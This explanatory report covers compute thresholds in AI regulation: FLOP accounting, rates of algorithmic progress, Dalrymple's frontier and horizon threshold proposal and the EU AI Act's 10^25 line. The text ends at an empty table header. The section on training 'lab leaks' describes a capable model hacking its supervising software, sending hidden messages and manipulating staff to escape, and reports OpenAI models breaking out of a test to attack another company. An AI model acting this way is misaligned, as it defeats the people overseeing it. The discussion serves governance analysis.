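# Compute thresholds in AI regulation, and whether limiting compute delays AI development

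## What training compute is and how a rule can use it

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations set in law. A developer that uses more than that number to train an AI model may have to report and test the model, or may have to stop. The United States introduced the first such threshold in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union included another in its AI Act in 2024. Both measures imposed duties on developers of large models but did not stop them from building the models. Some researchers and legislators want to restrict the computation itself to slow AI development. Whether that would work depends on how closely a model's abilities track the computation used to train it, and on how long that relationship stays the same.

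### Totals and speeds

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer gradually adjusts as it works through training data. Each adjustment requires multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations (FLOP), and the total number performed during training is the model's training compute. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 article that came largely out of the Institute for Law & AI, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed.

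Multiplying a chip's speed by the time it runs gives the total number of operations it performs. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, roughly a thousand A100s would need a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. They would take longer in practice because chips in real training runs fall well short of their rated speed.

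The notation is easy to misread because "FLOPs" can mean a number of operations, while "FLOPS" usually means operations per second. The American order of 2023 used both measures. Its threshold for models was 10^26 operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the order's threshold for computing clusters as 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at exactly that speed passes 10^25 operations in 28 hours and 10^26 in under twelve days. A reader who overlooks the difference in units will wrongly think the cluster threshold is a million times stricter than the model threshold.

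Nobody has to watch the machines to estimate a total. For the language models in common use, a standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from counting operations per parameter per token: about two to process the token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European line of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26.

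The formula covers pre-training, the main training run on bulk data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because the later fine-tuning phases they knew of usually added about 1% and, except for one small robotics model, never more than about 14%. Since then, developers have put far more compute into a later stage that trains models to reason, so a count of pre-training alone now leaves out more than it did.

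### Why regulators count operations

Compute is a practical basis for a rule because a regulator can learn the size of a training run before the model exists. A large run requires tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of money, so developers work out its size beforehand. Tests of what the model can do are only possible once there is a model to test. Compute is also a single number, and a cloud provider can check it against usage records without seeing the customer's code or data. Such checks are still mostly a possibility, and Ansari points out that the European and American rules rely on figures developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

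Training also costs more as compute increases, so a high compute threshold leaves out small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for one of 10^26, assuming a price for Nvidia's H100 chip that they call rather optimistic. University groups and most start-ups do not spend that much on one model.

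Training compute is only loosely linked to danger. Researchers have found that a model's loss, or its error in predicting text, falls predictably as training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these correlations is imperfect, so compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Harm also depends on factors that compute doesn't measure, such as how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can withstand that misuse.

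They conclude that a threshold should serve as a first filter, picking out the few models that need capability tests and a risk assessment. The results then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. The cruder the measure, they argue, the less burdensome and more easily reversed the duties it triggers on its own should be. Pistillo and colleagues agree, calling the threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Other fields of law already use thresholds this way. In an ecological assessment, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and studies the site in detail if it does. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary" and argues that regulators should be able to replace the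 metric as well as the number.

The researcher Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that compute is a poor guide to risk and that fixed lines may soon be obsolete. The filter argument answers her first objection fairly well, since a screening test can be useful even if it is wrong about many individual models. It works less well for dangerous models that fall below the line, because nobody examines them more closely. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer cannot cut compute without also making the model less capable. That is true for a fixed training method, but developers can change the method. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer can shift compute from training to use, letting a model trained with less compute work longer on each answer. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger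 model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute.

### Duties, bans and caps

The filter argument supports a compute threshold that triggers duties. Lawmakers can also ban training runs above a threshold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers a regime in which states ban all such runs and gather large stocks of AI chips into monitored data centres. A compute cap instead limits how much compute a company may use for some purpose, whatever the size of any single model. SB 27, a California bill of December 2026, would let the largest developers use at most a set percentage of their compute for frontier research and development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*).

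The right threshold depends on how a rule uses it. A threshold set too low puts some harmless models through needless tests if it triggers duties, but prevents those models from being built if it triggers a ban. This is why Heim and Koessler hold that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Setting a ban's threshold too high is worse, because it allows dangerous models to be trained. Barnett's regime works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and everything a developer can train below the threshold is safe, and the second condition favors a lower threshold. A cap doesn't require judging individual models, since its purpose is to change the pace of research. Its success depends on how much of that pace comes from compute and how much from better ideas.

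### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress also weakens any fixed compute threshold over time. The term refers to improvements in methods and data that let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. Researchers express this progress as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new technique halves the training compute needed for a given capability, the same amount of training compute provides twice as much effective compute.

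According to Barnett, published estimates suggest that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. The high figure comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the most advanced AI development. Scher sorted models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks and, for each score level, traced how the smallest amount of compute that had reached it fell over time. The weighted average of these rates was about 60 times a year, and the median was 16.

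Part of the gap arises because the two studies measured different things. Ho's team looked only at pre-training, while Scher included gains made after it. Scher also measured catch-up, meaning how much compute others need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers can distil the leader's model, and they know the goal is attainable. Progress at the frontier, where no stronger model exists to copy, may well be slower. The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a legal threshold, because a dangerous capability is just as dangerous when a follower reaches it. Whether a cap would delay the leading companies depends more on the frontier rate.

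The data are also thin. Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the gain in capability that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity. Any errors in the inputs carry over into the estimate, and companies rarely publish their training compute. In Scher's full analysis, the rate at single score levels runs from about 2 times a year to about 30,000, with the higher figure coming from a line fitted to six models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, gives a central estimate of 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress at all) to 50 depending on which family of models was used for calibration. Even the standard estimate of 3 times a year has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data, a range that includes Scher's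 headline figure.

There may also be no single rate of efficiency improvement to find. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations of the period one at a time from small models and measured the loss of efficiency. Even with other innovations from the literature included, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. They argue that much of the rest appears only at larger amounts of training compute. The transformer, the design behind current language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas actually comes from applying a few old ones with more compute. This is a long extrapolation, because the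 experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusions extend to 10^23.

Even so, the slow end of the range is not a safe assumption. Scher compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The later one scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, but it used many more tokens per answer, which offset some of the saving. One critic of Scher's method, who challenged it in detail, still agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up, and forecast that the compute needed would fall roughly thirteenfold over the following year. Scher estimates 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho now guesses 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

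### How fast a line erodes

Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute today, and this requirement falls by the same factor every year. The number of years until it needs only 10^24 FLOP is the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of that factor. A tenfold fall, from the American threshold of 10^26 to the European one of 10^25, takes half as long.

| Yearly reduction in compute | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
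|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 times | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 7 months | 1.1 years |

Legislatures can revise a number every four years. Every thirteen months would be hard.

Falling chip prices add to the effect. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the run costs $70 million at the start and $700,000 once the compute requirement has dropped a hundredfold. They also report that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so if the drop takes 4.2 years, the run would cost about $175,000. By then the threshold no longer separates rich developers from everyone else. The falling requirement also reduces the amount of hardware inspectors have to look for. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), calculate that if the requirement falls threefold each year,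 a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, even as the compute needed for any given capability falls below it. Heim and Koessler think it is unclear whether regulators should raise or lower a threshold that triggers duties. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, but experience may show that models just above it are harmless, and a lower threshold would cover developers who can't easily afford to comply. If the threshold instead marks where a ban begins, Barnett argues that regulators must lower it once developers can train a dangerous model below it, and must monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train such a model, governing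 AI through compute would probably become infeasible, so Barnett's regime also restricts research into more efficient training.

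## The 2023 proposal for a frontier threshold and a horizon threshold

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes online as davidad, proposed rules with two compute thresholds in *Compute Thresholds*, a short post published on the forum LessWrong on 22 July 2023. Inspectors would have to oversee any training run above the lower one, the frontier threshold, while it happens. Runs above the higher one, the horizon threshold, would be banned without special approval. Both thresholds would move over time, and the size of a run would include the computation used to make any earlier models it draws on.

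The London AI company Conjecture published *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) a day before Dalrymple's post. The paper recommends both thresholds under the same names and links to his post for the details. Conjecture wanted a British government body to enforce them, while Dalrymple wrote his rules for a group of states acting together.

### An accident during training

The post's aim, stated in its full title, is to reduce the risk of a "lab leak" accident during training runs. The term compares a model to a virus that escapes from the laboratory studying it. Rules about release don't prevent such an escape, because nobody decides to release the virus. A model gains abilities during training, and it could in principle become able to break into computer systems or manipulate the staff around it weeks before the run ends. In that case, testing only the finished model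 would be too late.

Dalrymple's post does not describe how an escape would happen, but *A list of core AI safety problems*, which he posted a month later, suggests that a very capable model might hack the software that supervises it, or send out hidden messages and trick people into helping it. This remains speculative for pre-training, because the model only predicts text and its predictions go to the software that scores them. Models have more opportunity to escape in later stages of training, when developers now have them write and run code. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test, rather than a training run, and attacked another company, Hugging Face.

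Conjecture gives another reason to intervene early, which applies even if no model ever acts on its own. If a failed test only blocks deployment, the developer still has the finished model. Someone could leak or steal it, and the developer could use it internally or deploy it in another country. Conjecture therefore wants evaluators to test saved copies of the model during training and end the run if one fails.

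Dalrymple thinks models below the frontier threshold can safely be tested only after training, as long as their outputs have not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems. He adds that these models could still be misused. A commenter on his August list argues that catastrophic misuse becomes possible at a lower level of technology than catastrophic accidents. If so, a frontier threshold set at the right level for accidents is too high for misuse, and other rules have to cover the models below it.

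### Inspectors, a ban and an exception

The inspectors would work for a state or an international body and specialise in evaluating frontier training runs. Dalrymple would bar anyone with a past or present conflict of interest with the company under inspection, but would prefer inspectors with frontier AI experience. Few people would meet both conditions, because a handful of companies employ most people with that experience.

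During the run, inspectors test the model for dangerous capabilities at several points. A fixed fraction of the run's compute goes to oversight, so the resources for testing grow with the run. Dalrymple doesn't suggest a figure, but even 1% would let inspectors run the model on 3% as many tokens as it was trained on, because running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it. For Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to about 470 billion tokens.

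Extra compute helps less with a basic weakness of such tests. Conjecture points out that testers learn only about the capabilities their prompts happen to bring out, and can't tell how many they have missed. A dangerous model may therefore pass every test, which is a good argument for having a horizon threshold as well as inspection.

Inspectors may pause a run at any sign that the model is becoming too dangerous for the precautions around it, so the same model might be allowed to continue training in a well-secured facility but not in a poorly secured one. Dalrymple would grade precautions against standards for cybersecurity, formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) and determinism (the same inputs always produce the same result). His August list recommends deterministic computation as a way to keep unintended outside signals from reaching the model. He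 acknowledges that most of these standards do not exist yet. Until they do, inspectors have little to measure precautions against, and companies have little to cite in an appeal.

The company has a right to appeal for permission to continue, but the post sets no deadline for a decision. At Heim and Koessler's figure of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, each day's pause in a 100-day run would cost about $700,000 unless the company found other work for the chips. Knowing this, some inspectors might hesitate to stop a run on ambiguous evidence.

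Above the horizon threshold, the burden of proof shifts to the company, which must persuade a supermajority of an international board of experts that its safety mechanisms are adequate. The representatives of every state that is party to the rules must then agree. Neither the European Union nor the United States has enacted a prohibited tier of this kind.

Unanimity gives every member state a veto. A country far behind in AI could block a rival's training run for commercial or military reasons, even if the safety case is strong, and each new member makes approval harder. Those who want the ban to hold may welcome that. But the horizon threshold rises every day, which weakens the veto. If it doubled each year, a company that wanted to train a model with twice the permitted compute could wait a year instead of seeking approval.

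### Lines that move

The daily increase is meant to prevent a jump in capabilities at the end of a pause. Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for two years while companies keep buying chips. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so when the freeze ends, a company could be ready to train a model with 25 times as much compute as the last one. Society and safety researchers would have no experience with models of intermediate size. If the threshold instead rises slightly every day, companies reach those sizes one after another. A threshold that doubles each year rises by only 0.19% a day.

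How much this matters depends on how far companies catch up after a pause. *Cruxes for overhang*, another LessWrong post, compares two possibilities for a leading laboratory that resumes larger runs. It may continue at its old rate of progress, or it may quickly return to where it would have been without the pause. The post predicts something in between but leaves open where. If laboratories resume at the old rate, a pause delays development without causing a dangerous jump, and the daily increase shortens that delay without any benefit.

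A schedule also raises the limit whether or not safety research has progressed. The horizon threshold forbids a run because nobody can show that it is safe, yet the same run becomes legal on a date that anyone can calculate in advance. As a safeguard, Dalrymple would let the expert board vote to lower both thresholds when researchers discover a more efficient training method. He wants the procedure to be very rapid but legally formal.

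The board would have to use this power often. If the line doubles each year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the effective compute that the rules allow grows sixfold a year. To offset that growth, the board's cuts would have to lower the line sixfold in total each year, or twentyfold if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

Voting on individual discoveries suits a published breakthrough better than the many small improvements that companies make and keep to themselves. Even for a published method, the board would struggle to decide how far to lower the threshold, because the compute a method saves can depend on the size of the run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. The post also has no rule for a run that was legal when it began but exceeds the threshold once the board lowers it. Exempting such runs would encourage companies to start large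 ones early, and stopping them would give companies a reason to fight every reduction.

Regulators could instead define a threshold relative to the largest training run at the time, an option described in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). This would work reasonably well for a frontier threshold, since it would keep inspectors focused on the few leading developers without needing a fixed schedule. It makes little sense for a horizon threshold, because a ban on runs more than twice as large as the current record, for example, would let companies keep doubling the record.

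### Counting a model's ancestors

Most rules measure the compute used in a model's own training run. Dalrymple's proposal counts every computation in the model's causal history since September 2021. This includes the training of any base model it started from, any model that may have generated some of its training data, and the ancestors of those models. A reply to a reader's question under the post gives the example of a foundation model that one developer fine-tunes and another fine-tunes again. The compute for all three runs counts towards the size limit for the final model.

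He also adjusts for the format in which a computer stores numbers. FP8 uses eight bits for each number and FP16 sixteen, which makes FP16 more precise but slower. Since an operation in a more precise format may contribute more to what a model learns, Dalrymple converts all operations into "standard FLOP". A multiplication counts as 0.7 in the four-bit format NF4, 1 in FP8, 1.2 in FP16 and 1.33 in the 64-bit format. He calls these weights negotiable. Ideally, researchers would set them by training models that differ only in number format and comparing how well they predict text.

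Suppose a developer takes an existing base model and trains it further on text that a stronger "teacher" model has written. The new run looks small, but the count does not:

| Part of the model's history | Operations | Format | Weight | Standard FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New training run | 2 × 10^24 | FP8 | 1.0 | 0.2 × 10^25 |
| Base model | 8 × 10^24 | FP16 | 1.2 | 0.96 × 10^25 |
| Teacher model | 3 × 10^25 | FP16 | 1.2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
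| Total | 4 × 10^25 | | | 4.76 × 10^25 |

The total is about 24 times the compute of the new training run, even without the computation the teacher model used to write the text. Three quarters of the total comes from a model that the developer may never have had. Adjusting for number formats raises the total by only about a fifth, much less than counting the earlier models does. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which would put the same model at 8 × 10^24 operations, the compute used to pre-train its base model.

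The ancestry rule stops developers from using distillation to stay below a threshold, and it mainly affects followers. If a leading company builds each model on its previous one with five times as much compute, the earlier generations together add only 25% to the latest run's count. The count for a follower that builds on the leader's model may multiply, as in the example.

But the rule counts all the compute used to train a teacher model, whether the developer used a thousand of its sample answers or a billion. That error may be tolerable for a threshold that triggers inspections, but it is serious for one that triggers a ban. In the example, the base model and teacher contribute 4.56 × 10^25 operations before the new run begins. If the horizon threshold were lower than that, even a brief run to correct a safety fault would need the approval of every state.

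### Old data and missing records

A safe harbour exempts a developer from tracing the history of its inputs if the model's parameters start as random numbers and its data consists of pieces that provably existed before September 2021, joined in random order. Random starting values carry nothing over from an earlier model, and shuffling prevents anyone from using the order of the data to pass on another model's work. Dalrymple doesn't explain the date, but most of GPT-4's training data ended then, and ChatGPT was released more than a year later.

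The safe harbour has a loophole. A developer could use a powerful model to pick the most useful pages from an archive of old text. The compute used to train that model would not count, because every page would predate September 2021 and the pages could still be in random order.

Outside the safe harbour, the rule may cover far too much. It includes any model that "may have been used" to generate some of the data, and web pages written since late 2022 include text from ChatGPT and many other models, usually without a label. Under a strict reading, the training compute of every popular chatbot would be added to that of a small university model trained on recent web pages. The post sets no minimum amount of generated text that a teacher model must contribute before its compute counts.

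Developers often couldn't calculate the total compute behind a model. A start-up that fine-tunes another firm's model or buys training text from that firm may not know how much compute the firm used. Regulators could require each company to certify a total and supply it with its model, but this would work only for companies under their jurisdiction. Totals for models released before the rules would have to be estimated.

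Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, contains a later version of the ancestry rule. Aguirre also traces computations back through earlier models and counts the teacher of a distilled model, but he stops where a person has made a significant change to the input. He leaves out discarded trial models. His version removes the arbitrary date and should exclude much of the web text that people have reworked. But regulators must decide which changes are significant, and a company could pay people to edit a teacher's answers just enough to qualify.

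### What the proposal leaves to others

The post gives no number for either threshold, so nobody can say which models it would have covered in 2023 or would cover now. The choice of number matters, because later proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts the ban at 10^24 operations, while *Keep the Future Human* starts it at 10^27.

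Dalrymple also leaves licensing, registration of training plans, chip tracking and verification to future work, although his main rule depends on them. Inspectors can't oversee a run from the start unless they know it is planned, which is why Conjecture wanted companies to register large runs in advance. Verification is hardest just below the frontier threshold, where a developer has the most to gain from understating its total. Dalrymple mentions cryptographic proofs as a possible method, since they might let a developer demonstrate the size of a computation without revealing its contents.

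He presented the thresholds as part of a larger plan, in which they would hold others back while researchers developed a safe way to use very powerful AI. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes "effectively-global" compute thresholds, and monitoring to enforce them, to address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first.

Dalrymple no longer expects states to agree to this. In a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, he said his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that everyone with enough compute to be dangerous would follow a common safety method. He now thinks China's effort to make its own advanced chipmaking machines has ruined the incentives for a joint slowdown, because a country that expects to stop depending on its rivals for chips has less reason to accept limits. He also thinks AI safety work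 has gone well enough that governments fear their own systems less than they fear a rival that cheats. He still considers a slowdown technically possible, and said a serious accident could change governments' minds. He thinks the United States and China could reach an agreement today that would restrict public access to the most capable models but leave both countries free to keep training larger ones.

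## The European Union's line at 10^25 operations

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company may train a model of any size without asking permission, but it has legal duties if it offers the model in the EU. Models trained with more than about 10^23 operations usually count as general-purpose, and their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce its risks and protect it against theft.

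### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but doesn't explain how a developer can check this. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rough test, under which a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. The eight models of roughly that size that it examined had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train.

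The Commission suggested 10^22 operations in an earlier draft, according to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the number because the smallest models in its original sample came from universities and non-profit groups, which had trained them only for research.

The definition overrides the test in unusual cases. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces these parts of the Act and follows the guidelines when it does.

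### Crossing 10^25

Article 51 reserves the stricter duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as AI improves. The threshold of 10^25 operations is a fixed substitute for it: above that number, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. (A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name.)

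Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the notification is due then, perhaps months before the model is finished. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and explain the calculation. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute, because the Commission treats all its later training and updates as part of the same model.

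Early notification resembles the advance registration that Conjecture wanted. The Commission encourages informal contact during training, but notification doesn't involve inspections of the training run.

The provider can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results along with details of the model's design and data. Safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers a model risky even if its provider manages the risk well. The stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

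Allowing providers to rebut the classification partly makes up for the threshold being fixed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, one of the most advanced models of 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. A new model trained with that much compute would be far from the frontier in 2026, and its provider would have a good case for an exemption. As the frontier moves further above 10^25, more providers will have such a case, and the Commission must consider each one separately.

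The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Act's criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*, include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a less advanced model can pose systemic risk through its reach or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out longer tasks. A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

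This power partly answers the objection that compute thresholds miss dangerous small models. But somebody has to notice the danger first, and providers of models below 10^25 operations have no duty to look for it.

### The added duties

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out the duties at each level. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity throughout the model's life. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's parameters and a model copying its own parameters to an outside system. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules unless they pose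 systemic risk.

Providers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice. Those that don't sign the code must explain how they meet the same duties, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and model access.

Because the duties depend on placing a model on the market, a company may avoid them by using a model only internally. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. However, the Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used its strongest model only to develop better AI might meet neither condition.

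### What counts towards the total

For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the operations that directly update the model's parameters. The 10^25 count generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data (text or images produced by another model). If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data does not count, because providers can't always tell that data apart from other public data.

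The European Commission's count excludes compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and research done only to inform staff. It also excludes the training of a "teacher" model used for distillation, and this exclusion is the largest difference from Dalrymple's ancestry rule. The Commission does not convert between number formats, so an operation in a four-bit format counts as much as one in a 64-bit format.

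The example from Dalrymple's proposal shows how much these choices matter. Training the teacher took 3 × 10^25 operations and training the base model took 8 × 10^24. A developer then used 2 × 10^24 to train the base model further on text written by the teacher. Suppose the teacher has 400 billion parameters and wrote 500 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, writing the text took another 4 × 10^23. If one company did all this and kept the text private, the European total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Dalrymple's method gives 4.76 × 10^25 standard FLOP, even without counting the writing of the text, because it includes the teacher's training and multiplies the base model's and teacher's operations by 1.2 for their number format. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, gives 8 × 10^24.

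A provider can calculate the total from the model's size and its data, using the 6 × N × D formula, or from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the running time and the share of the rated speed achieved. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%. A provider that used 1.17 × 10^25 operations could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring both calculations so that regulators can compare them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the paper found that the simple formula gave a total only about 6% below a more detailed calculation.

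### Changing another company's model

The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, a company that exceeds this threshold also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission. The documentation duties cover only the modification.

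The threshold for modifications is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost roughly $9 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today but expects more to do so as companies spend more on them.

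If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the mark is a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that is about a quarter of the normal mark. A modifier can therefore become a provider after using much less compute when the original developer is secretive than when it documents its model openly.

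The one-third test also leaves a gap just below 10^25. If the base model in the example above belonged to another company, the modifier would not become a provider, because the modification uses at most 30% of the base model's compute. Nobody would have to notify the Commission, even though the finished model took more than 10^25 operations in total. The Commission could still treat the change as significant, since the test is only indicative, or designate the model, but it would first have to find out about it.

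### The power to move the line

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full new legislative process. The possible reasons listed in the article include better algorithms, which favor a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which favors a higher one.

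The European Commission (2025) used its scientific advisory body, the Joint Research Centre, to release six outside studies on classifying models. In one of them, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that the 10^25 threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk but take up regulators' time. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would review it twice a year. Their recommendation does not represent the Commission's position. Raising the threshold also looks less safe since Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that strong models can come from training runs below 10^26.

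The European Commission had not changed the threshold by 27 July 2026, the date of the consolidated text on its *Article 51* page. That text includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, and marks no change to Article 51. Raposo, who considers the Act too strict, called the package's changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argued that the EU had mostly given itself more time. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

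The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

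*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began. By October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) was reporting criticism of the pace of enforcement and its resources.

### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI publicly lists models that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 models, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. It rates its estimates as high-precision for only nine of the 33. Developers disclosed too little about many of the others, so Epoch AI inferred their compute from benchmark scores or from the hardware the developer owned. When it tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large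 could put a model on the wrong side of the line, since several on the list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25.

Many more models exceed the lower threshold of 10^23 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found at least 324 that had probably passed it by May of that year.

To forecast the numbers, Kumar and Manning began with the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of it on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the training compute. Their simulation drew models of each size until the compute ran out. They ran it 1,000 times, varying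 the assumptions about growth and about how much compute the largest model would use.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals, while the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
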